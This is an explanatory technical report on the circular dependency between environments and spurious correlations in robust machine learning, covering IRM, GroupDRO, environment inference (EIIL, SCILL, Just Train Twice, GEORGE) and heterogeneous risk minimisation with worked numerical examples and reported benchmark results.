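# The circular dependency between environments and spurious correlations in robust learning

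## Spurious correlations, environments and why each seems to need the other

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a relation between an input feature and the label that helps a model predict on its training data but does not hold elsewhere. A model that recognises cows partly by the grass around them relies on such a correlation and will tend to fail on a cow on a beach. Many methods for training more robust models compare data from several environments, such as different hospitals, countries or cameras, to find these correlations. They treat a feature as invariant if its relation to the label stays the same in every environment, and as spurious if that relation changes. The model may use the invariant features, but training discourages it from relying on the spurious ones.

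Comparing environments can only reveal correlations that differ between them. Showing that the correlation between cows and grass is spurious takes one set of photographs in which cows nearly always stand on grass and another in which they do so less often. But collecting or sorting photographs this way seems to require already knowing that grass is the problem. Researchers have called this a circular dependency and have proposed several ways of breaking it.

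### How ordinary training picks up shortcuts

The usual way to train a model is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which means choosing the parameters with the lowest average loss over all training examples. The loss measures how wrong each prediction is. The average does not depend on where an example came from or why a feature predicts the label, so if using grass lowers the average loss, the model will tend to use it. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) add in their survey, *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, that ERM favours such a feature when it is easier to learn than the one the developer intended.

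Waterbirds is one of two artificial datasets that recur throughout this literature. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. In this line of work, a group is a combination of the label and another attribute, here the background, so Waterbirds has four groups. The smallest, waterbirds on land, has only 56 of the 4,795 training images.

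Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network on these data with ERM. Its average accuracy on test images, weighted to the proportions of the training set, was 97.3%, but its worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where it did worst, was only 60.0%. Most of the later work reports worst-group accuracy. The network had classified every training image correctly, including the 56 of waterbirds on land, but it generalized poorly to new images from that group.

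In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) built the other dataset, Colored MNIST, from the MNIST images of handwritten digits. They labelled digits 0 to 4 as 0 and digits 5 to 9 as 1, then flipped each label with a probability of 25%. A classifier that identifies every digit by its shape therefore predicts the label correctly only 75% of the time. They then coloured each image red or green. Colour matches the final label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other, and 10% in the test environment.

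Colour thus predicts the label better than shape does in training, but very poorly in testing. In an equal mix of the two training environments, colour agrees with the label 85% of the time, and where colour and shape point to different labels, colour is right in about 65% of cases. A model that minimises average error should therefore follow colour. Arjovsky and colleagues found that ERM produced such a model, with 87.4% accuracy in the training environments and 17.1% in the test environment.

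Mixing the data also removes the evidence that colour's correlation with the label is unstable. When the environments are kept apart, colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other, while shape agrees 75% of the time in both. Pooled data don't record where each example came from, so colour's 85% agreement looks like any other useful correlation. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that the makers of the original MNIST mixed their data on purpose. The digits came from different writers under different conditions, and shuffling them made the training and test data more alike but lost the information about what holds across writers.

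### Two objectives and what they take as given

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), the method that Arjovsky and colleagues proposed, turns this comparison into a training objective. Let Φ(x) stand for the representation of an input x, meaning the features that the model extracts from it. IRM looks for a representation on which one and the same classifier is optimal in every environment. For the usual loss functions this amounts to the condition

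E[y | Φ(x) = h, e₁] = E[y | Φ(x) = h, e₂]

for every pair of training environments e₁ and e₂ and every value h that the representation takes in both. In words, examples that look the same to the model must have the same expected label wherever they come from. A representation that keeps only colour violates the condition on Colored MNIST, because a red image has label 1 with a probability of about 0.8 in one environment and 0.9 in the other. A representation that keeps only whether the digit is above 4 satisfies it, at 0.75 in both. So does one that maps every image to the same value, provided the two labels are equally common everywhere, and for this reason IRM asks for low error as well as invariance.

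Imposing the condition exactly means solving one optimisation problem inside another. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replaced it with an invariance penalty, and their practical version, IRMv1, minimises

Σₑ ( Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · ‖∇_w Rᵉ(w · Φ)‖² ), with the gradient taken at w = 1.

Here Rᵉ is the average loss in environment e, Φ now gives the model's output directly, w is a dummy number that multiplies that output, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. If scaling the output slightly up or down would lower the loss in some environment, the gradient there is nonzero, which increases the penalty.

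Colored MNIST shows why this detects reliance on colour. The classifier's score is in log-odds. For a model that uses only colour, the best score is ±1.39 where colour is right 80% of the time (the logarithm of 0.8/0.2) and ±2.20 where it is right 90% of the time, so no single score is best in both environments. A model that uses only shape does best with ±1.10 in both. IRM reached 70.8% accuracy in training and 66.9% in testing, close to the 73.0% test accuracy of an oracle that saw only greyscale images. However, the penalty only approximates the condition, and *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reports variants of Colored MNIST on which IRMv1 fails, most clearly when colour is the invariant feature.

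IRM assumes that each training example is labeled with its environment, that the environments share the relation worth keeping, and that they differ enough to rule out all others. Arjovsky and colleagues proved a guarantee for the linear case, which requires more than d − r + d/r suitably varied environments when the input has d dimensions and the representation has rank r. They had no such result for the nonlinear case. They observed that two environments were often enough in practice, but their evidence came from small problems they had designed themselves.

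Group distributionally robust optimisation (GroupDRO), the method of Sagawa and colleagues, makes a different use of divided data. It chooses the parameters θ that minimise

max over groups g of E[ℓ(θ; (x, y)) | g],

which is the expected loss ℓ of the worst-off group. A model that relies on the background gets most waterbirds on land wrong, and the maximum reflects those errors however few such birds there are. The method does not work by itself in large networks. A network that fits every training image perfectly has no loss left in any group, so the average and the worst case no longer pull in different directions. With standard settings GroupDRO reached 76.9% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training after one pass through the data it reached 86.0%, while ERM, stopped equally early, managed 6.7%.

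GroupDRO requires a group label for every training example, but not at test time. Sagawa and colleagues defined the groups using their prior knowledge of the spurious attribute, and Ye and colleagues call it a strong assumption that this information is available. The knowledge can be inexact, but someone still has to think of an attribute closely related to the spurious one. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, the task is to predict hair colour, and the person's sex is the spurious attribute. Sagawa and colleagues replaced the annotation of sex with one for wearing lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, which gave 64 groups. The model still reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the four original groups, compared with 86.7% using the right attribute and 37.8% for ERM.

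Some authors use "group" and "environment" as synonyms, but GroupDRO and IRM need their data divided differently. All members of a Waterbirds group have the same label, so the groups cannot serve as environments for IRM, which depends on how the label varies with the features inside each environment. The two training environments of Colored MNIST would not help GroupDRO either. Colour predicts the label correctly 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other, while shape does so only 75% of the time in each, so a model that uses colour beats one that uses shape even in its worse environment. To stop GroupDRO from producing a model that relies on colour, one would have to divide the images by both colour and label, which requires knowing that colour matters.

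### Three meanings of "spurious"

So far, this report has followed Arjovsky and colleagues in calling a feature spurious when its relation to the label changes in other environments. Statisticians traditionally call a correlation spurious when neither variable causes the other and the relation comes from chance or a common cause. In machine learning practice, people also commonly call a correlation spurious because they do not want the model to use it for the purpose at hand.

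Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 papers to see why researchers call a correlation spurious. In 44% of the papers the reason was that the correlation fails to generalise, in 36% that it is irrelevant to the task, in 28% that it is harmful, and in 18% that a human would not use it. (A paper could give more than one reason.) Only 4% relied on a causal definition. One of their examples of relevance is Waterbirds, a dataset built on the assumption that the background has no bearing on what kind of bird is in the picture. That assumption is a judgment about the task, since habitat is real evidence about a bird and a birdwatcher might well use it.

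These meanings pick out different correlations, and a method that compares environments can only act on the unstable ones. Bell and Wang mention that the range of the tides and the brightness of the night both follow the phase of the moon. Neither causes the other, so a statistician would call their correlation spurious, but it is stable and quite good for prediction, so comparing environments gives no reason to discard it. The same is true of a stable correlation that the developer doesn't want the model to use. If a person's sex predicted some outcome equally well in every available dataset, IRM would treat it as an invariant feature.

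Bell and Wang also discuss a model that predicted pneumonia from chest X-rays partly from a metal token that technicians place on the patient. One can object that the token has nothing to do with lungs, that the model may fail at a hospital where technicians place it differently, that a physician would not diagnose this way, or that patients may come to harm. Comparing hospitals addresses the reliance on the token if the token's relation to the disease differs between them. If the relation were the same in all of them, the comparison would find nothing, but every objection except the failure to generalise would still stand.

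In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) argues that no meaningful definition of spuriousness is possible without domain knowledge. He uses a toy model of restaurant reviews, in which each sentence has a subject ("the pizza"), a linking phrase ("was" or "wasn't") and a description ("delicious"). Reviewers in this model tend to praise pizza and complain about sushi, and a parameter α sets how strong this tendency is. At α = 0.6, 80% of the pizza reviews are positive. The word "pizza" then predicts the sentiment, even though replacing it with "sushi" would not change whether a review is favourable. Another population of reviewers could easily have the opposite tendency.

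"Delicious" and "wasn't" will usually correlate with the sentiment too, but those words do affect it. In Eisenstein's model, these correlations all disappear only if α is exactly 0 and reviewers use negation in exactly half of the positive and half of the negative reviews. Otherwise, a test for correlation with the label cannot distinguish "pizza" from "delicious". To distinguish them, we need domain knowledge about how the words of a review determine its sentiment.

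Eisenstein also connects the causal meaning with the unstable one. Complex systems usually consist of fairly independent parts, and a change of domain tends to affect only a few of them, so correlations without a causal basis are less likely to survive the change. The two meanings should therefore often overlap, although the tides show that they need not. His argument about correlations concerns a single body of data. If α differed between two sources of reviews, comparing them would show "pizza" to be unstable and "delicious" to be stable without any theory of reviews, but someone would first need to have two such sources.

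### The circle in both directions

Matymov, Tran and Filippone (2025), in *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery*, describe the resulting problem as a "fundamental paradox", because one has to know the environments to identify the spurious correlations, but defining good environments requires knowing which correlations are spurious. They say it affects IRM, GroupDRO, REx (which penalises differences in loss between environments) and CORAL (which aligns feature statistics across environments). Liu, Hu and colleagues (2021) had earlier called it a "circular dependency" in *Heterogeneous Risk Minimization*. To divide pooled data into useful environments, they need the features whose relation to the label varies, but they need the environments to find those features.

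Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, show that for a model that relies entirely on a spurious feature, the most revealing partition puts the examples where that feature agrees with the label in one environment and the examples where it disagrees in the other. On Waterbirds, one environment would contain the birds on their usual backgrounds and the other the birds on unusual ones. The background would predict the label perfectly in the first environment and be wrong every time in the second. Creager and colleagues acknowledge that making this split requires either prior knowledge of the spurious feature or a model that already extracts it.

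Trying arbitrary partitions does not get around this. Arjovsky and colleagues note that two random halves of a dataset follow the same distribution, so comparing them reveals nothing, while splitting on an arbitrary variable can produce differences but may destroy the invariance one hopes to find. Colored MNIST provides an extreme example. Suppose equal numbers of images from its two training environments are pooled, then divided into those whose labels Arjovsky and colleagues flipped and those whose labels they left alone. Shape agrees with the label 0% of the time in the first group and 100% in the second. Colour agrees with it 85% of the time in both, because the colours were assigned using the final label, whether or not it had been flipped. By the invariance condition, colour is now the stable feature and shape the spurious one. Dividing the same images by whether colour agrees with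 the label reverses these roles, and the condition itself gives no reason to prefer either division.

Still, environment labels sometimes come with the data, so the circle is not a strict contradiction. A scan may be labelled with the hospital it came from, and a photograph with the country where it was taken. Researchers can use such labels to run IRM without knowing what the spurious feature is, and on Colored MNIST the algorithm is given no information that colour is spurious. Arjovsky and colleagues had this kind of case in mind when they asked researchers to stop shuffling together data from different sources. But whether the available labels help depends on luck or judgment.

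### Cats, dogs and signatures

Liu and colleagues illustrate the point with photographs of cats and dogs. Each photograph has a background, water or grass, and the signature of a photographer, Irma or Eric. There are two training environments, each with equal numbers of cats and dogs. In both, 90% of the cats are in water and 90% of the dogs are on grass. In the first environment, Irma signed all the water pictures and Eric all the grass pictures, while in the second, Eric signed the water pictures and Irma the grass pictures.

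Comparing the albums shows that the signature is a spurious cue, because the probability of a cat given Irma's signature is 0.9 in the first album and 0.1 in the second. Given water, the probability is 0.9 in both, so the background passes the test for invariance even though it is not part of what makes an animal a cat. We can now split each album into the 90% of photographs with the usual pairing of animal and background and the 10% with the unusual pairing.

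| Environment | P(cat given water) | P(cat given Irma's signature) |
|---|---|---|
| First album, whole | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Second album, whole | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| First album, usual pairings | 1 | 1 |
| First album, unusual pairings | 0 | 0 |
| Second album, usual pairings | 1 | 0 |
| Second album, unusual pairings | 0 | 1 |

After the split, the figure for water is 1 in one group and 0 in the other, so the background fails the test as clearly as the signature did. The photographs are the same, but someone had to sort them by whether the background fits the animal, and nobody would think to do that without already suspecting the background. The example is simplified in that the animal alone determines the label, so a model that could recognize the animal perfectly would not need the background. The danger of relying on a spurious feature is greater when the intended feature is hard to recognize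 or the labels are noisy, as they are in Colored MNIST.

Liu and colleagues state the general point as a theorem. Any representation that is invariant across every environment the model might meet is also invariant across the training environments, since those are among them, but the reverse need not hold. With few training environments, too many features look invariant, and a method such as IRM may keep any of them. Adding environments does not necessarily help. Another theorem shows that a new environment leaves the set of invariant representations unchanged if the label relates to the best representation found so far in the same way as before. For example, adding any number of albums in which photos with water still showed a cat 90% of the time would not reveal that the background is spurious.

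Environment labels therefore help only if the spurious correlation differs between environments, and the size of the difference also matters. Matymov and colleagues compared IRM on two versions of Colored MNIST. With the original training environments, where colour agrees with the label 80% and 90% of the time, IRM reached 66.8% accuracy in the test environment. With environments at 80% and 20%, it reached 72.2%, close to the ceiling of 75%. Some of that gain probably arises because the 20% environment resembles the test data, where colour agrees with the label 10% of the time, and nobody could have chosen that environment without knowing that colour was the spurious feature.

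Researchers have proposed five kinds of methods for obtaining useful environments without that knowledge. Creager and colleagues first train a model by ERM, which they expect to be biased, and use its mistakes to infer a partition of the data. Liu and colleagues learn the environments and the stable features together, so that a better estimate of either can improve the other. Auxiliary information from outside the inputs and labels, such as the time or place of a recording, may indicate which examples share a source. Causal discovery is a search for the variables that determine the label, and its best-known method here, invariant causal prediction, finds sets of variables whose relation to the label holds across known environments. Matymov and colleagues generate environments by transforming the inputs and learn how often to apply each transformation, but a person still has to specify the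 family of transformations.

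## Inferring environments from a biased model's mistakes

A model that relies on a shortcut makes most of its mistakes where the shortcut fails. If a network tells waterbirds from landbirds by the background, it will tend to misclassify waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. Anyone who has the labels can collect those mistakes without knowing the backgrounds. Since ERM often learns the shortcut, one can train a model by ERM and form environments based on where it errs. *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data* (Creager, 2023) describes this as taking advantage of ERM's preference for shortcuts.

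The case for this approach is strongest on datasets where ERM does worst, because the more a model depends on the shortcut, the more closely its mistakes coincide with the examples where shortcut and label disagree. The approach also requires no new data and no guess about what the shortcut might be. However, it relies on mistakes caused by the shortcut, and some will come from blurry pictures or wrong labels instead. If ERM has learned the intended feature, its mistakes are the examples where that feature doesn't predict the label. Creager and colleagues found that in this situation their method failed on Colored MNIST, while ERM did well.

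### Three steps and one objective

Their method, Environment Inference for Invariant Learning (EIIL), has three steps:

1. Train a reference model, usually by ERM, and freeze it.
2. Give every training example a probability of belonging to each environment, and choose these probabilities so that the frozen model's IRM penalty is as large as possible.
3. Freeze the environments and train a new model from scratch on them, with IRM, GroupDRO or any other method that needs environments.

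The second step turns IRM around: the model stays fixed, and the search changes the environments to make the penalty large. Write Φ̃ for the reference model and qᵢ(e) for the probability that example i belongs to environment e. The search maximises

C(q) = Σₑ ‖∇_w R̃ᵉ(w · Φ̃, q)‖, with the gradient taken at w = 1,

where R̃ᵉ(Φ̃, q) = (1/N) Σᵢ qᵢ(e) · ℓ(Φ̃(xᵢ), yᵢ).

R̃ᵉ is the loss in environment e, with each of the N examples weighted by its probability of being there. Because the probabilities are continuous, the search can use gradients. Creager and colleagues use two environments and store one number per training example. They start from random values, run 10,000 gradient steps on Colored MNIST and 20,000 on Waterbirds, and then randomly assign each example to an environment according to its probability. On Waterbirds this adds little training time, with a total of 4.74 hours compared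 with 4.72 for GroupDRO alone. They also tried updating the model and the environments alternately, but saw no benefit.

The only inputs are the labelled training data and the reference model. Matymov and colleagues mistakenly write that EIIL uses causal discovery and "requires access to the underlying causal graph"; none of the three steps uses a graph. Proofs about when such a method succeeds do make assumptions about how the data arose, but a user can run the algorithm without knowing whether those assumptions hold.

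### Ten photographs

Suppose we run the search on five photographs of waterbirds and five of landbirds, with four of each on the usual background. The reference model uses only the background, and gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.8 when the background is water and 0.2 when it is land. Its log-odds score f is then +1.39 for water and −1.39 for land. With y = 1 for waterbirds and y = 0 for landbirds, each photograph contributes (σ(f) − y) · f to the gradient, where σ(f) is the model's probability for "waterbird".

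| Photographs | Number | Model's probability of "waterbird" | Contribution of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 4 | 0.8 | −0.28 |
| Waterbird on land | 1 | 0.2 | +1.11 |
| Landbird on water | 1 | 0.8 | +1.11 |
| Landbird on land | 4 | 0.2 | −0.28 |

The contributions cancel over all ten photographs because the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the pooled data. They also cancel within each environment if both environments hold the same mix of photographs, so C(q) is 0. But if one environment holds the eight photographs with the usual background and the other holds the remaining two, the sums are −2.22 and +2.22. After division by N = 10, C(q) is 0.44, and no other split gives a higher value.

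For any binary classifier with a single output and the usual log loss, an example's contribution is negative if the model classifies it correctly and positive if it does not. C(q) adds the absolute values of two sums, so it is largest when contributions of opposite sign are in different environments, with all the correct predictions in one and all the mistakes in the other. Gradient steps may not reach this exact maximum, and on Waterbirds the inferred environments mostly, but not completely, followed this pattern.

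In the example, the mistakes are exactly the photographs where background and bird disagree. This is the split described earlier as the most revealing one for a model that relies entirely on a spurious feature. Creager and colleagues state that result as Proposition 1: if the model uses only a binary spurious feature z, the worst split is y = z against y ≠ z. They measure how far two environments violate the invariance condition by the average of

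|E[y | Φ̃(x), e₁] − E[y | Φ̃(x), e₂]|,

which cannot exceed 1 when y is 0 or 1. Given water, the expected label is 1 in the first environment and 0 in the second, and given land it is the reverse, so the split reaches the bound. For a model that uses only colour, the two environments that come with Colored MNIST give a difference of just 0.1.

Training an invariant learner on these environments in the third step encourages it to drop the background and keep the bird. If the reference model uses both the background and the bird, the environments may still be useful, but the proposition no longer guarantees that they are the most revealing.

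### The binned version and an empty solution

Creager and colleagues also give a faster version that needs no gradient search. It groups examples with similar reference model outputs into bins, then splits each bin by label, putting one label in the first environment and the other in the second. This makes the difference between the environments as large as possible.

The ten photographs fall into two bins, one with water and one with land. When the labels inside each bin are separated, either label can go to either environment. Putting the waterbirds from the water bin with the landbirds from the land bin gives the useful split into correct predictions and mistakes. Another option is to put the waterbirds from both bins in one environment and the landbirds from both in the other. The difference in expected labels is 1 in each bin for both splits, so they are equally good by this measure.

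The second split, which puts all examples with one label in one environment and all those with the other label in the other, is useless for finding the shortcut. One could make it from the labels alone, without a reference model. The expected label is then 1 in one environment and 0 in the other whatever a feature's value, so every feature that predicts the label imperfectly violates the invariance condition as badly as the background does. Creager and colleagues nevertheless state this solution first, though they note that others are equally good.

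Whether the gradient search can also arrive at the split by label depends on how the IRM penalty is calculated. Creager and colleagues give a proof that this split maximises the penalty too, but the proof adds up the penalty separately for each bin. In the objective that their algorithm uses, contributions from different bins can cancel, and for the ten photographs they cancel completely. The five waterbirds contribute −0.28 four times and +1.11 once, which sum to 0 apart from rounding, and so do the contributions of the five landbirds. The split by label therefore gets the highest possible score when the penalty is added up by bin, but the lowest possible score under the algorithm's actual objective.

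Creager and colleagues report that their binned procedure separates mistakes from correct predictions when the reference model is confident, meaning that its outputs fall only in a bin near 0 and a bin near 1. This split avoids the empty solution as long as the model's predictions depend on the input. If the model gives every example the same prediction, its mistakes are all the examples with the other label, so splitting by mistakes again splits by label.

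### Results in 2021

The main experiments compared EIIL with ERM and with a method that received environments or groups from a person.

| Dataset and measure | ERM | EIIL | Method given environments or groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, test accuracy | 13.8% | 68.4% | 65.5% (IRM) |
| Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy | 60.3% | 78.7% | 84.6% (GroupDRO) |
| CivilComments, worst-group accuracy | 61.6% | 67.0% | 69.8% (GroupDRO) |

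For Colored MNIST, Creager and colleagues pooled the 50,000 training images, discarded the environment labels, and used ERM for the reference model and IRM for the final one. EIIL did slightly better than IRM with the original environments. The larger contrast between EIIL's environments may explain this, but the 2.9-point advantage is close to the standard deviations over ten runs (2.7 and 2.3 points). Using a hand-coded reference model that saw only colour led to 68.0% accuracy, about the same as using the ERM reference model, which suggests that ERM had found the shortcut about as well as a person could have specified it.

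On Waterbirds, Creager and colleagues used GroupDRO in the final step. GroupDRO can use the inferred split because a model that relies on the background does badly in the environment of unusual backgrounds. Average accuracy hardly changed, at 96.9% compared with 97.3% for ERM. They trained the reference model for only one pass through the data, and models trained for longer worked less well. Sagawa and colleagues had found that a fully trained network classifies every Waterbirds training image correctly, so it has no mistakes to split on. Creager and colleagues suspect that ERM picks up the background early in training because it is easy to compute, but they did not test this separately.

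In CivilComments, the model has to recognise toxic online comments, and ERM does poorly on comments associated with certain identity groups. The gradient search was slow on the 269,038 training comments, so Creager and colleagues split the comments by the reference model's mistakes. They selected the reference model together with the rest of the system, using the system's worst-group accuracy on labelled validation data. The selected reference model was a constant classifier, which predicts the same class for every comment.

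The biased model's mistakes were all the comments of one class, so the whole procedure amounted to GroupDRO with the class label as the environment, as Creager and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix. The gain from 61.6% to 67.0% is real, but it came from balancing toxic and non-toxic comments rather than from inferring a shortcut. The empty solution therefore occurs in practice, and it produced one of the method's three headline results.

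### Two criteria for useful groups

*When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) derives two necessary conditions that a set of inferred groups must meet for invariant training on it to remove a shortcut. A group here is any inferred subset of the data, which EIIL calls an environment. The derivation assumes that the invariant and spurious features are independent given the label, and that the groups depend only on the spurious features and the label.

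They call the first one falsity exposure. Let h be anything one can compute from the spurious features. If the relation between h and the label is the same in every group, then h must carry no information about the label at all:

if P(Y | h, g) = P(Y | h, g′) for all groups g and g′, then P(Y | h) = P(Y).

Otherwise some part of the shortcut predicts the label and looks invariant, and Chen and colleagues prove that the best model under the invariance condition uses it.

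The other criterion is label balance, which requires the ratio P(Y = y | g) / P(Y = y′ | g) to be the same in every group. EIIL clearly violated it on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the model must predict whether one sentence follows from the other. The ratio of label 0 to label 1 was 2.87 in one inferred group and 0.17 in the other. Suppose an invariant feature is three times as common with label 0 as with label 1. Among examples that have this feature and one of those two labels, the odds of label 0 are 3 × 2.87 = 8.6 in the first group and 3 × 0.17 = 0.5 in the second, or probabilities of 90% and 34%. The feature therefore fails the invariance test only because the groups contain different proportions of labels.

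On Colored MNIST, splitting by the mistakes of a colour-only model satisfies both criteria, since the two labels are equally common and colour is equally reliable for both. Chen and colleagues show that adding a second shortcut can break the first criterion. Suppose colour agrees with the label 90% of the time, and a small black patch in one of two corners agrees 70% of the time, independently of colour given the label. A reference model that uses both will follow colour whenever they conflict, so its mistakes are the images whose colour disagrees with the label. The patch agrees with the label 70% of the time both among those images and among the rest, so it appears invariant and the final model will use it.

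The split by label meets both criteria as formally stated. An informal reading of label balance would rule it out, because one group contains only waterbirds and the other only landbirds. The formal version, however, compares only labels that occur in both groups, and here there are none, so the split passes by default. It also passes falsity exposure, because no feature has the same relation to the label in both groups. The criteria are necessary conditions, and a useless split can meet them as written. They better address the more general complaint that maximising a penalty doesn't by itself produce useful groups.

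Chen and colleagues propose a different method, SCILL, which groups examples with similar reference predictions, whatever their labels. Starting from the whole training set, it tests whether the reference model's log-odds still differ between the two labels, splits the set at the median prediction if they do, and repeats this for each part. It then weights each example by P(y) / P(y | g), so that every group has the same proportions of labels. The ten photographs would form a water group and a land group. In the water group, each of the four waterbirds gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and the one landbird gets 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, so both kinds have a total weight of 2.5 and the background no longer helps to predict the bird.

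They prove that this removes the shortcut if the reference model is the best possible predictor from the spurious features alone. In an experiment with colours and patches as above, 25% label noise limits a shape-only model to about 75% accuracy. On test images where neither shortcut worked, ERM reached 50.6%. With the IRM penalty, EIIL also reached 50.6%, and SCILL reached 62.5%. Choosing settings on data from the test distribution raised EIIL to 63.6% and SCILL to 67.5%.

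Further tests support both criteria. When Chen and colleagues used the true shortcuts instead of a trained reference model, with the same favourable choice of settings, SCILL's groups led to a result of 70.2%, compared with 63.9% for a split into majority and minority. Deliberately upsetting the label balance of SCILL's groups reduced their result to 59.4%.

The MNLI results are weaker evidence about the circular dependency. Word overlap between the two sentences is a known shortcut on MNLI, and the HANS test set is built so that this shortcut fails. With the IRM penalty, SCILL reached 69.1% on HANS, against 65.4% for EIIL and 64.9% for ERM. But as Chen and colleagues explain in their appendix, the reference model on MNLI was a classifier trained on hand-crafted features, including whether every word of the second sentence also occurs in the first. The experiment therefore compares two ways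 of using a shortcut that somebody had already identified and built a model around.

### Other ways to use a biased model

Several related methods also start from a biased model but differ in what they take from it. *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) trains a biased and a debiased network at the same time. Creager and colleagues describe how the two networks' relative losses on each example set its weight in training the debiased one, so there is no partition. The biased network minimises (1 − p^q)/q, where p is the probability it gives to the correct label and q is a setting between 0 and 1 (unrelated to EIIL's assignment probabilities). Compared with the usual log loss, this multiplies each example's gradient by p^q. At q = 0.7, an example with p = 0.8 keeps 86% of its gradient and one with p = 0.2 keeps 32%, so training emphasises examples the network already gets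 right and makes it more biased.

When Creager and colleagues ran this method on Colored MNIST with q = 0.7, its accuracy was 15.0% in training and 90.0% in testing, well above the 75% that a model using shape can reach. The debiased network had learned to predict the opposite of what the colour suggested, which is right 15% of the time in training and 90% of the time in testing. With q close to 0, accuracy was 96.6% in training and 30.6% in testing. These runs tested a rival method on a dataset that suits EIIL, but the first result shows why test accuracy alone is not enough to judge whether a model has become invariant.

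*Just Train Twice* (2021), by Evan Liu and colleagues (not the team behind *Heterogeneous Risk Minimization*), is simpler. According to Creager and colleagues, it splits the training set into examples an ERM model gets right and examples it gets wrong, then trains a second model in the ordinary way with a fixed weight for each part. Users tune these weights on validation data with group labels. With the ten photographs, counting each of the two mistakes four times makes the background right and wrong equally often. A larger weight would make the background point to the wrong label more often than the right one, much as colour did for the debiased network above. EIIL can start from the same split, but an invariance penalty also discourages a model from using the shortcut in reverse, because a reversed shortcut varies just as much between the environments.

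EIIL averages the loss within each environment, so examples in the smaller environment count for more even without the penalty. Creager and colleagues tested how much this weighting contributes by itself. They resampled census records so that 94% of the men and 6% of the women in the training data were labeled high-income, and reversed these figures in the test data. EIIL reached 79.8% accuracy. With the same environments but no penalty, accuracy was 69.2%, and IRM with random environments reached 17.6%. Most of the improvement over random environments came from the split and the weights it implies, and the penalty added about ten points.

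Creager and colleagues describe GEORGE, the method in *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020), as clustering the reference model's outputs separately for each class, treating the clusters as hidden subclasses, and passing them to GroupDRO as groups. It does not use the model's mistakes directly. If the model responds strongly to the background, waterbirds on land should form a different cluster from waterbirds on water, even if the model classifies both correctly. GEORGE therefore aims to find groups like the four in Waterbirds, each with one label, whereas EIIL looks for environments that contain both labels.

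In Creager and colleagues' experiments, GEORGE reached only 12.8% on Colored MNIST, no better than ERM. They suggest that label noise breaks GEORGE's assumption that each useful environment contains a single label. That explanation seems incomplete, because each of the four combinations of colour and label also contains a single label, and training GroupDRO with those combinations as groups should discourage it from relying on colour. The clustering may have failed to recover those groups, but the reported accuracies are not enough to determine where the method failed.

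## Learning environments and stable features together

EIIL infers its environments once, from a reference model that it never corrects. If that model relies partly on the intended feature, the environments will partly reflect that feature too. Liu and colleagues instead propose heterogeneous risk minimisation (HRM), which infers environments repeatedly. HRM starts with a rough guess at the spurious features and uses it to infer rough environments. It then compares these environments to improve the guess, and uses the improved guess to infer better environments.

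Circular dependencies like this are common in statistics and can usually be handled. Clustering, for example, requires the cluster centres to assign points to clusters, and the assignments to find the centres. Standard clustering algorithms start from arbitrary centres and alternate between the two tasks until nothing changes. HRM alternates in the same way between inferring environments and learning stable features. The first partition does not have to isolate the shortcut, as long as the shortcut's relation to the label differs somewhat between the parts. Comparing the parts can then expose the shortcut, and sorting the examples by that feature alone gives a sharper partition. If this works, a user needs neither environment labels nor a reference model that happens to have the right bias.

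Creager and colleagues had also tried alternating, without benefit, but they updated the environments using the model that was learning to be invariant. As such a model stops relying on the shortcut, its outputs contain less information about where the shortcut fails. HRM avoids this problem by sorting the examples by the features that the invariant model leaves out.

### The loop, step by step

HRM works on inputs with separate, meaningful features, such as the columns of a table:

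1. Treat all the features as suspects.
2. Cluster the training examples by the relation between the suspect features and the label, and use the clusters as environments.
3. Learn a mask M, with one entry per feature, that keeps the features whose relation to the label is stable across these environments.
4. Make the remainder, (1 − M) ⊙ x, the new set of suspects and return to step 2. The symbol ⊙ means that each feature is multiplied by its own entry.

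Most clustering methods put examples with similar inputs together. HRM puts examples together if the same rule connects their suspect features to their labels. Each cluster j has its own regression model fⱼ, and hⱼ(ψ, y) is a normal density for the label y with mean fⱼ(ψ) and variance σ², where ψ stands for the suspect features. The clustering minimises

L_c = −(1/N) Σᵢ log Σⱼ qⱼ · hⱼ(ψᵢ, yᵢ),

where qⱼ is the share of cluster j and the user chooses the number of clusters. The search uses expectation-maximisation, which alternates between two calculations. It first computes the probability that example i belongs to cluster j, which is qⱼhⱼ divided by the sum of the same quantity over all clusters. It then refits the regressions and shares, weighting the examples by these probabilities.

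Suppose two equally large clusters predict y = ψ and y = −ψ, with σ = 0.5. An example with ψ = 1 and y = 0.8 is 0.2 away from the first prediction and 1.8 away from the second, so it belongs to the first cluster with probability 0.998. If ψ is 0.1 and y is still 0.8, the distances are 0.7 and 0.9, and the probability falls to 0.65. Examples with a weak suspect feature are therefore hard to assign to a cluster, whichever source they came from.

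In the third step, HRM trains a model with parameters θ on the masked inputs M ⊙ x and minimises

E_e[Lᵉ] + λ · trace(Var_e(∇_θ Lᵉ)),

where Lᵉ is the loss in environment e plus a charge for every feature that the mask keeps. The second term is an invariance penalty. It grows when different environments would push the parameters in different directions. Because choosing features outright makes the optimisation unstable, Liu and colleagues use random gates between 0 and 1 and learn how far open each gate should be.

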